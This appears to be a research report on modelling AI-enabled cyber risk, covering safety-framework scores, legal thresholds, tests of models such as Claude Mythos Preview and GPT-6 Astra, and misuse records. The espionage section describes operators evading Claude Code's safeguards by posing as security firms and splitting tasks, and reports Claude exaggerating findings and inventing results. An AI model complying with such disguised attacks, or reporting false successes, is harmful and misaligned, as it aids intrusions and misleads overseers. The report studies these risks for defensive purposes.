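In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

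The table shows the median score in each of the four areas assessed. The last column uses the best score any company achieved on each criterion, so it shows what one company could score by copying the others' best practices.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
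| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk modelling belongs to the first area, where companies get credit for explaining how a risk could develop into harm, classifying known risks, and looking for unknown ones. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. This weakens any safety argument that relies on a complete list of pathways to harm, such as the inability argument.

The second area covers what a company does with its risk models, including how much risk it will accept. Every company scored below 25% on defining this limit, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. Even the companies' best practices combined scored only 39%, so they can't fix this just by copying each other. For governance, they could borrow established arrangements from other industries, but the median score for having a senior executive responsible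 for risk was zero.

A company can score low without being careless, because Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments and gave no credit for doing more than promised. They also checked whether a commitment existed more than how good it was. Their criteria follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, who also worked on this assessment, which says that companies should state acceptable risk as a probability and a severity. Someone who thinks such numbers are premature would worry less about the low scores on analysis, but would still have reason to worry about vague wording.

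### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. It remains unclear what counts as a violation. Companies therefore have some reason to keep their promises vague, since a precise threshold is easier to break.

The law concerns "catastrophic risk". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to meet the company's legal duties, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. A thousand ransomware attacks that each cost $1 million would do $1 billion in damage in total, but they would not cross the threshold unless they were part of the same incident.

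Under SB 53, a cyberattack also counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A worm that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help would probably fall outside this part of the definition, however much damage it caused.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish how they manage such risks, and uses the same threshold of $1 billion in damage. Neither law specifies how a company should build a risk model.

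Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories agree to describe scenarios in which a model causes large-scale harm, model how each could unfold, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. In a template that METR (2025) based largely on the Code, companies also estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier, which would give them time to prepare safeguards.

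OpenAI's governance framework covers California and the EU. Its top two cyber tiers closely follow High and Critical. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, and it promises not to release a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But the framework's sections on analysing and accepting risk contain no figures for any of these quantities, so readers can't tell how much risk OpenAI accepts.

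OpenAI's newer governance framework could also weaken the legal effect of its *Preparedness Framework*, because OpenAI names the governance framework, not the older document, as the one California's law requires. It is therefore doubtful whether breaking the *Preparedness Framework*'s rule about halting development would by itself lead to a fine.

### One billion dollars or hundreds of billions

OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm is at least $200 billion, or at least 200 times California's $1 billion. NotPetya cost roughly $9 billion in total, which is far below OpenAI's threshold but well above California's, although a court might not count lost profits as damage to property. Even the worst of the three worm attacks that Lloyd's imagined, at $193 billion, would fall just short of $200 billion.

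A risk model can show what each threshold leaves out. As an invented example, suppose an attack that costs $4 billion has a 5% chance of happening each year, and one that costs $300 billion has a 0.2% chance. The smaller attack contributes $200 million a year to expected damage and the larger one $600 million. A rule that covers only harms above $200 billion would exclude about 96% of expected attacks but cover three-quarters of the expected damage.

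Someone who mainly wants to prevent ruinous disasters might be satisfied with that rule, but a hospital that expects to be among the victims of a $4 billion attack would not. They could agree on every number in the risk model and still disagree about where to set the threshold. They might also disagree about how much risk to accept in return for the AI model's benefits, or whether people who gain nothing from the AI model should have to bear any risk from it.

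The two figures also serve different purposes. California uses its figure to determine which risks a company has to address in public, and a fairly low threshold is reasonable for a duty to explain. Abilities that meet OpenAI's threshold get the company's strictest treatment, which can go as far as halting development. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

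Neither figure is a complete risk threshold, because neither includes an acceptable probability. Almost any widely used technology has some chance of contributing to $1 billion in damage. A company that will not accept a 1% yearly chance of such a loss has a very different policy from one that will not accept a 10% chance.

### Testing abilities or limiting risk

Capability thresholds are useful mainly because evaluators can test whether a model meets them before release, without first settling contested forecasts. In the worm study, for example, estimates of whether any team of ten would release a worm differed enormously, and no laboratory test can resolve that disagreement. A company that had to resolve it before acting might not act in time. But the company can find out fairly quickly whether a model writes elite exploits, and regulators can check that result more easily than a forecast.

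The forecasts still affect the choice of threshold, but they are harder to see there. They can also go out of date. If companies began to install patches within a day, the same exploit-writing ability would be less dangerous. If attackers found a way to spread worms without elite exploits, a model well below the threshold could be dangerous.

Risk thresholds have a different advantage: they can show whether safeguards are enough. If a company knows how much additional harm it will accept, it can work out how much its safeguards have to prevent:

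**share of added harm to prevent = 1 − acceptable added harm / added harm without safeguards**

Suppose a company accepts $100 million a year in added expected damage from worms. Halstead and Righetti estimated $1–10 billion for their hypothetical model. Safeguards would have to prevent 90% of the added damage at the lower end of that range and 99% at the upper end. A capability threshold would trigger safeguards in both cases but wouldn't show how strong they need to be.

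OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where attackers tried to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the refusal rate isn't the share of harm prevented. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also scans conversations for misuse and restricts some accounts, so the real chance could be much lower. To decide whether these measures are sufficient, OpenAI needs to estimate how much harm would get past them and set a limit to compare it with.

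The same example shows why companies hesitate to rely on risk thresholds. Under the lower damage estimate, the safeguards could fail ten times as often as under the higher one and still meet the threshold, so a company eager to release a model could choose the lower estimate. Stelling and colleagues reply that a company without a stated threshold still accepts some level of risk, which it sets implicitly through its choice of safeguards. Publishing the threshold lets outsiders criticise it and notice if the company later raises it. This seems right, provided the company also publishes the estimate it compares with the threshold.

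A company can combine thresholds based on risk with thresholds based on capability. It can use a risk model to decide which abilities to test and how strong the safeguards must be, then use capability tests to decide when those safeguards become necessary. It would need to revisit the risk model as attackers and defenders change, but wouldn't have to repeat the whole analysis for every release.

Capability thresholds also can't distinguish between models that have passed the highest one. OpenAI has no cyber level above Critical, so a successor to Astra could be far more dangerous and still receive the same label. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from research to public release. Whether those safeguards are strong enough for a particular model depends on how much harm would remain with them in place, which the "Critical" label doesn't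 measure.

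## Claude Mythos Preview: what a strong test result shows

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the general public. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write exploits for them, mostly without human help after a first instruction. Anthropic gave it to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could start fixing their software before other models gained the same abilities. The model did very well in tests by Anthropic and UK AISI, but estimating harm from those results requires assumptions about who would use the model, what they would attack, and how well the targets defend themselves.

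### The same flaws, two models

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, which Firefox's developers then fixed. Anthropic asked each model to turn these flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway in another 29.

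Because both models worked on the same flaws, neither had easier targets. The 181 are successful attempts rather than separate flaws, since Anthropic had reported only 112 of Opus 4.6's bugs to Firefox. Anthropic gives no exact number of attempts, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. But the gap is too large to be luck unless Mythos Preview had far more tries.

Anthropic ran both models' exploits against an imitation of part of the browser, without the sandbox that normally keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. The comparison between the models still holds, but a real attacker would have needed another exploit to escape the sandbox, so none of the 181 exploits could have taken over somebody's computer on its own. In a separate case, Mythos Preview linked four flaws into an exploit that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

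A second test required the models to find flaws as well as exploit them. Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 got past level 2 only once, reaching level 3. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

Like OpenAI's Astra, Mythos Preview sometimes drew on published work when tested on old flaws, including instructions for exploiting some known Linux flaws. Carlini and colleagues therefore concentrated on unknown flaws, and the model found thousands that it rated as serious. One was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

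Outsiders could check little of this at first, because developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws when Anthropic published its results. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic sent them the most severe reports first, so the rest may be less reliable.

### Simulated networks without defenders

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview independently and reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared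 with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The model failed the other range, Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial site. This was weak evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers it had to get through first.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, since two equally able versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed, make a real improvement more likely. A developer that relies on a model's failure in a test therefore has to check which version failed.

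Neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and the model started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that the results can't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

A simple calculation shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of success when nobody is watching, and each of its 32 steps has an independent 3% chance of alerting someone who stops it. Then:

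**chance of success = 0.6 × 0.97³² ≈ 23%**

If each step has a 10% chance of raising the alarm, only 2% of attacks succeed. The same test score is compatible with either figure, and UK AISI hadn't measured how often the model's actions would raise the alarm.

### When the tasks became too easy

UK AISI also estimates time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 80% reliability was 16 minutes. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the time horizon of the leading models was doubling every eight months. In February, it revised that estimate to 4.7 months.

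Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same spring, were well ahead of both trends, but UK AISI couldn't establish by how much. To keep results comparable over time, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Even under this limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon, because evaluators need to see where a model starts to fail.

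Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that could do only 70% of all such tasks would have a 12% chance of being able to do all six. Human experts had timed few of the long tasks, so some of the difficulty estimates may be wrong. The earlier trend is more reliable, since leaving out any single model keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI therefore had good evidence of rapid progress up to February and of a further jump, but no reliable measure of the jump's size.

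### Which bottleneck, and for whom

Earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. This favoured defenders, because a company can fix a flaw as soon as someone finds it, while an attacker still has to write an exploit. Mythos Preview made writing exploits much easier.

How much that raises risk depends on the attack. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario for small companies, gangs without AI already get in 60% of the time and gain administrator rights 70% of the time. If perfect exploits raised both figures to 100%, attacks would succeed about 2.4 times as often. For a worm, Halstead and Righetti put the chance that lone professionals can write the necessary exploit at 0.1%, so the same improvement could make them hundreds of times more likely to complete that step.

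Anthropic's evidence about less skilled users is suggestive but limited. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to run code on another computer, left it overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues don't report how many engineers tried this or how often it failed. The engineers also worked at a leading AI company and presumably had help close by. A human uplift trial with ordinary programmers or lone hackers would be much better evidence.

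The costs were low. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old bug. The run that found that bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. One exploit that gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine took less than a day and cost under $2,000. That is too expensive for an OC1 hobbyist on RAND's scale, but a lone professional with an OC2 budget of $10,000 could afford several. These figures exclude the time of the experts who chose the targets and checked the results.

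The model also shortened the time between a patch and an attack. A patch shows attackers what was wrong with the old software, and a skilled researcher used to need days or weeks to turn that information into an exploit. According to Halstead and Righetti, Mythos Preview wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently patched flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. For attacks that follow a patch, an organisation's exposure is roughly:

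**days exposed = days to install the patch − days to write the exploit**

Suppose it used to take ten days to develop an exploit after a patch was released, and now takes almost no time. A company that installs patches after 30 days used to be exposed for 20 days and is now exposed for almost 30. A company that installs them after seven days used to be safe and is now exposed for almost the whole week.

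### The published exploits and GovAI's four criteria

The table compares some of the published results with Halstead and Righetti's four criteria for an elite exploit. They discuss the FreeBSD and Windows results, and the other rows are based on Anthropic's descriptions.

| Result | No action by the victim | Any code from a distance | Administrator's powers | Over 10 million systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
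| Full control of servers running FreeBSD, through a file-sharing service | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eight ways to gain full control of Windows | Depends on how the attacker gets in | No, starts on the machine | Yes | Yes |
| Firefox exploits from the comparison with Opus 4.6 | No, the victim must open a page | Only with the sandbox removed | No | Yes, before the patch |
| OpenBSD crash | Yes | No | No | No |

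The FreeBSD exploit comes closest, falling short only on reach, because few of the world's servers run FreeBSD. That limits the damage a worm could do with it, but is little evidence of how hard it would be for the model to write an equivalent exploit for more popular software. Such software may be better protected, or it may just have more users. An attacker could also try to combine exploits, for example by entering through one flaw and then using a Windows exploit to gain full control.

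Halstead and Righetti's bar for AI also requires more than a single elite exploit. A quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers must be able to write one within three months using publicly available AI. Anthropic's results came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, and no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available. Halstead and Righetti therefore judged that AI had not met the bar.

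They still couldn't rule out that an open-weight version without safeguards would meet it. They hadn't studied the model in depth, and Anthropic could describe only the small share of flaws that developers had fixed. Three months is also a long time compared with the one night that Anthropic's engineers needed. Elsewhere the study states flatly that current models can't develop elite exploits, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that nobody had publicly demonstrated one.

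### Epoch AI's review

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on several cyber benchmarks, and that its release had not led to a disaster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this criticism against the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. This is evidence against the claim that the two models were equally capable. Some earlier comparisons had used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. GPT-5.5's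 uneventful release is still some evidence that a model can do well on these tests without causing a disaster within weeks, although it had safeguards and smaller harms could have gone unnoticed.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it (about 3.6 times as high) in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so these organisations were probably searching much harder. If they spent ten times as much on the search, they found fewer flaws per dollar than before.

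The developers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and made four false reports, and curl's lead developer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. Results from one unusually well-checked program can't show how the model does on average, but they suggest that older models could find most of the flaws in curl. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic publicised. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code may be much easier than finding it among thousands of files.

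Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in this area may be that its reports are more often correct. If each report takes a day to check and nine out of ten are false, a security team needs ten days to confirm one real flaw. If only one in ten is false, the team needs about 1.1 days. It would confirm nine times as many flaws in the same time, even if the model were no better at spotting them. An attacker with few staff would benefit in the same way.

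### Restricting access

Anthropic gave about 150 vetted organisations early access to the model through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Restricting access changed how many attackers could use the model and how much time defenders had before someone else built an equivalent, but it didn't affect the model's capabilities or test scores.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They cite fuzzers, programs that look for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs. Fuzzers did help attackers, as some people had feared, but they are now a standard way to protect important open-source software. The organisations in Project Glasswing reported similar benefits. Palo Alto Networks said that in under three weeks, leading models had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a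 system. Carlini and colleagues still expect a difficult transition, in which attackers could be ahead if AI companies release models carelessly.

The early figures show why a head start may be too short. Mythos Preview could report flaws far faster than people could check and fix them. Anthropic generally publishes the details of a flaw within 135 days of reporting it, to press developers to fix it. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months, or roughly 120 to 180 days. At the short end of that range, attackers could have a comparable open model before some of the first deadlines passed, when many users would not yet have installed the patches.

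Sharing a model with 150 organisations also creates a risk of misuse. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance of letting an attacker in while the restriction lasts. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78%. With a 0.1% chance each, it is 14%. A stolen account would be much less serious than a stolen model, because Anthropic could close the account once it noticed the theft.

Anthropic moved from restricting the whole model to restricting certain uses. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos whose safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. The marginal risk is closer to that of Mythos for people who can get around the safeguards, and closer to that of the weaker model for everyone else. Three days later, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Fable for everyone. Lawfare reported that access returned on 1 July.

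The November releases, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, separate capability from access even more clearly. Anthropic describes them in its announcement as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to the public, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A test of the underlying model does not measure how often Fable's safeguards fail, which determines most of the added risk from its release.

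### The newest models on a hardened network

Other models soon passed Mythos Preview. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved an average of 59% of a set of simulated multi-stage attacks, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's figures for the same benchmark are 29% for Mythos Preview, 37% for its June successor, Mythos 5, and 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025.

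Irregular also tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than the easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for AI.

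UK AISI had meanwhile built a range to answer some of the objections to its earlier ones. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this range, a simulated company network with stronger security and no planted way in. The network had separate areas for office work, administration and research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each machine to block attacks. The models had no passwords and had to gain control of the research area.

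GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

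A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168, so a hobbyist with RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 could pay for five runs. This is a much larger change than the $2,000 Linux exploit, because the model did the work of a whole intrusion rather than one step. But UK AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which the hobbyist would first have to get past.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further reasons for caution. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, which UK AISI had not intended. No person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to alarms, so the range still couldn't measure the effect of active defenders. UK AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. On the other hand, the network was small and lacked the forgotten old systems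 that make many real companies easier to attack.

### What officials concluded

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's security, responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the test is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves.

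Haigh's judgement is based partly on what the NCSC knows about real networks, many of which may be less secure than the simulated one. The inference is reasonable, but it covers only part of the risk model. It doesn't include estimates of what share of networks are vulnerable, how many people would attack them, or what the attacks would cost.

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, went further in April, when he said that the time available for installing critical patches was falling from days to minutes (Sky News, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*, 2026). In November he and his agency told Britain to expect an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years (The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*). That forecast depends on attackers' willingness as well as their ability, and a cyber range cannot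 test willingness. Horne named China as the state best placed to carry out such an attack. He expected the damage to come from old weaknesses that AI lets attackers exploit on a much larger scale, rather than from new methods.

This is why the NCSC mostly gives familiar advice: disconnect systems that don't need the internet, replace those that nobody can patch, watch for intruders, and keep tested backups. The main change is that patches are due within hours rather than days. Haigh also advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Based on UK AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag, he expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Attackers who can run such a model themselves won't have to get past OpenAI's safeguards, so their success will depend much more on how well their targets are defended.

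## Banned accounts and reported attacks: checking the assumptions about attackers

Tests of an AI model mainly help estimate how often attacks succeed. SaferAI and GovAI based the other quantities in their risk models, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, largely on past attacks and expert judgement. Researchers can now check some of those assumptions against records of how attackers use AI, though each record covers only part of the calculation and leaves out undetected attackers.

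### The accounts Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The study left out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match the users' activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. It recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The table shows how many accounts used AI for some of these techniques.

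| Activity | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

These figures show what people wanted help with, but not which help made a difference. The 6.5% could mean that AI was poor at moving through networks, that attackers didn't need help with it, or that few got that far before Anthropic closed their accounts. Each explanation would lead to a different estimate of uplift for that step.

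Like Google's 12,000 recorded attempts, the sample leaves out anyone the company failed to catch. Lukošiūtė and Swanda showed how easily an attacker can phrase a request as ordinary technical work, and people who do this well are probably less likely to be banned. One gang can hold several accounts, so the 832 accounts may belong to fewer than 832 attackers.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the AI model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. They added the three parts instead of multiplying them so that an account with no known victim could still score highly. With equal weights, for example, an account that scored 90 on the first two parts and zero on the third would get 60, while multiplication would give zero. Adding is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but the researchers stress that the score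 doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

From the first half of the year to the second, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing and that their actions carry more risk. A rising share can't establish that the number of attackers is growing. If 600 of the accounts had come from the first half and 232 from the second, the number rated medium or higher would have fallen from about 200 to 130.

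The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. It could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better at catching riskier users relative to less risky ones. That is a large improvement, but Anthropic expanded its detection of cyber misuse after discovering an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, about halfway through the study. Its models also improved during the year, so the same request might have received a higher score later because the model gave more help.

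Some independent evidence suggests that attackers did start using AI more after breaking into networks. Observations of AI helping to find accounts inside a compromised network rose 8.9%, while those of AI-assisted phishing fell 8.6%. These changes are much smaller than the jump in risk ratings.

### Sorting attackers by skill

Technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of an account's risk score. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score to avoid counting it twice, then found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the remaining score, so skill explained only about 8% of the variation. Skill was also weakly linked to how many techniques people used. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter write-up of the study, gives an average of about 16 techniques for the least skilled users and 20 for the most skilled.

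This is a problem for risk models that sort attackers by skill and assume the less skilled can carry out only simple attacks. The worm study, for example, estimated that lone professionals were much less likely than a team of ten to complete the parts of the attack other than writing the exploit. An AI agent might close much of that gap without making the lone hacker more skilled.

However, the banned accounts don't show that beginners succeed as often as professionals. The score measures how concerning the use of AI was, and the most careful professionals may have escaped detection. In the trial that UK AISI commissioned from RAND, less skilled participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI. Both results can be true because asking for help with 16 techniques is much easier than making them work against a real target.

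A study of cybercrime forums presented at the 2026 showcase of CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, also found little practical gain from AI for most members. This is useful evidence about typical criminals, who aren't represented in a company's list of its worst users. But total harm can rise even if most criminals gain nothing. If 5% of attackers became ten times as productive and the rest stayed the same, the number of successful attacks would rise by 45%. The forum members who gain most may also have little reason to tell their competitors.

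Skill classes are still useful for describing attributes such as how much money attackers have, how long they will persist and whether they want to cause damage. Risk modelers can keep the classes and separately estimate what each class can do with a particular AI system. They would then need to revise those estimates when the system changes, even if the attackers don't.

### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

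Counting the steps at which AI helps can be misleading too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack on roughly 30 organisations using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by a group the company identified as Chinese state-sponsored. The operators told the agent they worked for legitimate security firms and gave it tasks that each looked harmless on their own. They chose the targets and approved important decisions, while the agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work.

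The group used 30 techniques from 13 of ATT&CK's 14 tactics, much the same as dozens of accounts with medium risk scores. Guru and colleagues still gave it the maximum score of 100, because it had built software that let the agent link the techniques and carry out most of the attack. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of coordination, so a risk model that only counted techniques would have rated the campaign as fairly ordinary.

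In the formula, coordination mainly affects the number of attempts. By the arithmetic of NIST's automation example, automating 80–90% of the work would allow 5 to 10 times as many attacks if staff time were the only limit. In one example from the campaign, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its work.

In practice the increase would be smaller. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. They also needed enough worthwhile targets and people to use the stolen information.

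Coordination can also affect the success rate. If the same agent carries out every step, its strengths and weaknesses affect all of them. Estimating each step separately for an average attacker may therefore understate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, as averaging beginners with skilled gangs did in the first section.

Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that meant five out of 30 targets, the success rate would be 17%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 35%. Anthropic saw only what the group did with Claude and had no comparable campaign by the same group without AI. The case is therefore good evidence that agents can carry out most of an intrusion campaign, but it doesn't show how much AI raised the group's success rate. It also includes no estimate of damage.

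### More attempts, but how many successes?

In autumn 2026, governments began to report many more attacks of this kind. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a marked rise since September in attacks using agentic offensive frameworks. These programs direct AI models through the steps of an attack, and security teams can also use them to test their own defences. One of them, ARTEX, appeared in July as a free download.

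The attackers mostly exploited old weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems among them. The difficult tests discussed in the previous section measure whether models can find unknown flaws, so they are a poor proxy for these attacks. A model far weaker than Mythos Preview could cause a large rise in such attacks if it kept searching through thousands of neglected systems.

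Easier searching also changes who becomes a target. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), argues that skilled attackers used to focus on valuable organisations because their time was scarce, whereas agents can examine everybody. Consistent with this, *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies*, published by Nippon.com, reports that leaks at firms with 300 or fewer employees nearly doubled in the first nine months of 2026, while those at the largest firms rose by a third. But more than half of that period was before ARTEX's release, so the new frameworks can't explain the whole increase.

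The number of attackers is harder to estimate. According to the same Infosecurity Magazine report, a security company found offensive frameworks running on 8,105 internet hosts. Some of these hosts probably belonged to legitimate testers, and one criminal group could run several hosts. Other attackers would have hidden their hosts from the search.

The FBI's 13 November alert about ARTEX, an AI-driven pentesting framework, shows how much one AI company's bans can miss. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that Chinese models were the most common in the attackers' installations the FBI examined, partly because they were cheap and rarely refused requests. Anthropic could close every malicious account it found without affecting attackers who relied on those models.

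People can also easily mistake attempted attacks for successful ones. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that one compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers of a backup service, but the FBI's text, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says only that attackers attempted to sign in to those customers' systems. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that Amazon recorded ARTEX agents in its decoy systems but couldn't verify the successes they reported on other systems. Claude reported false successes during the espionage campaign, so researchers shouldn't estimate success rates from agents' logs without checking them.

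On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the bureau didn't name the attackers or the agencies they targeted. The warning is evidence that some people are willing to attack such targets with these tools, but a risk model can't derive a success rate from it without the number of attempts and successful intrusions.

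### From counts to damage

Japan has some of the most detailed public figures. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a summary of recent data leaks from unauthorised access, records 303 reports in September 2026 and 830 in the first 16 days of October, a rise from about 10 a day to about 52.

The number of separate attacks may have risen by less than the number of reports. One attack on a large contractor could produce many reports, because the contractor and its clients may each report it. The figures are also preliminary and exclude reports that companies such as banks and telecoms firms file through other ministries.

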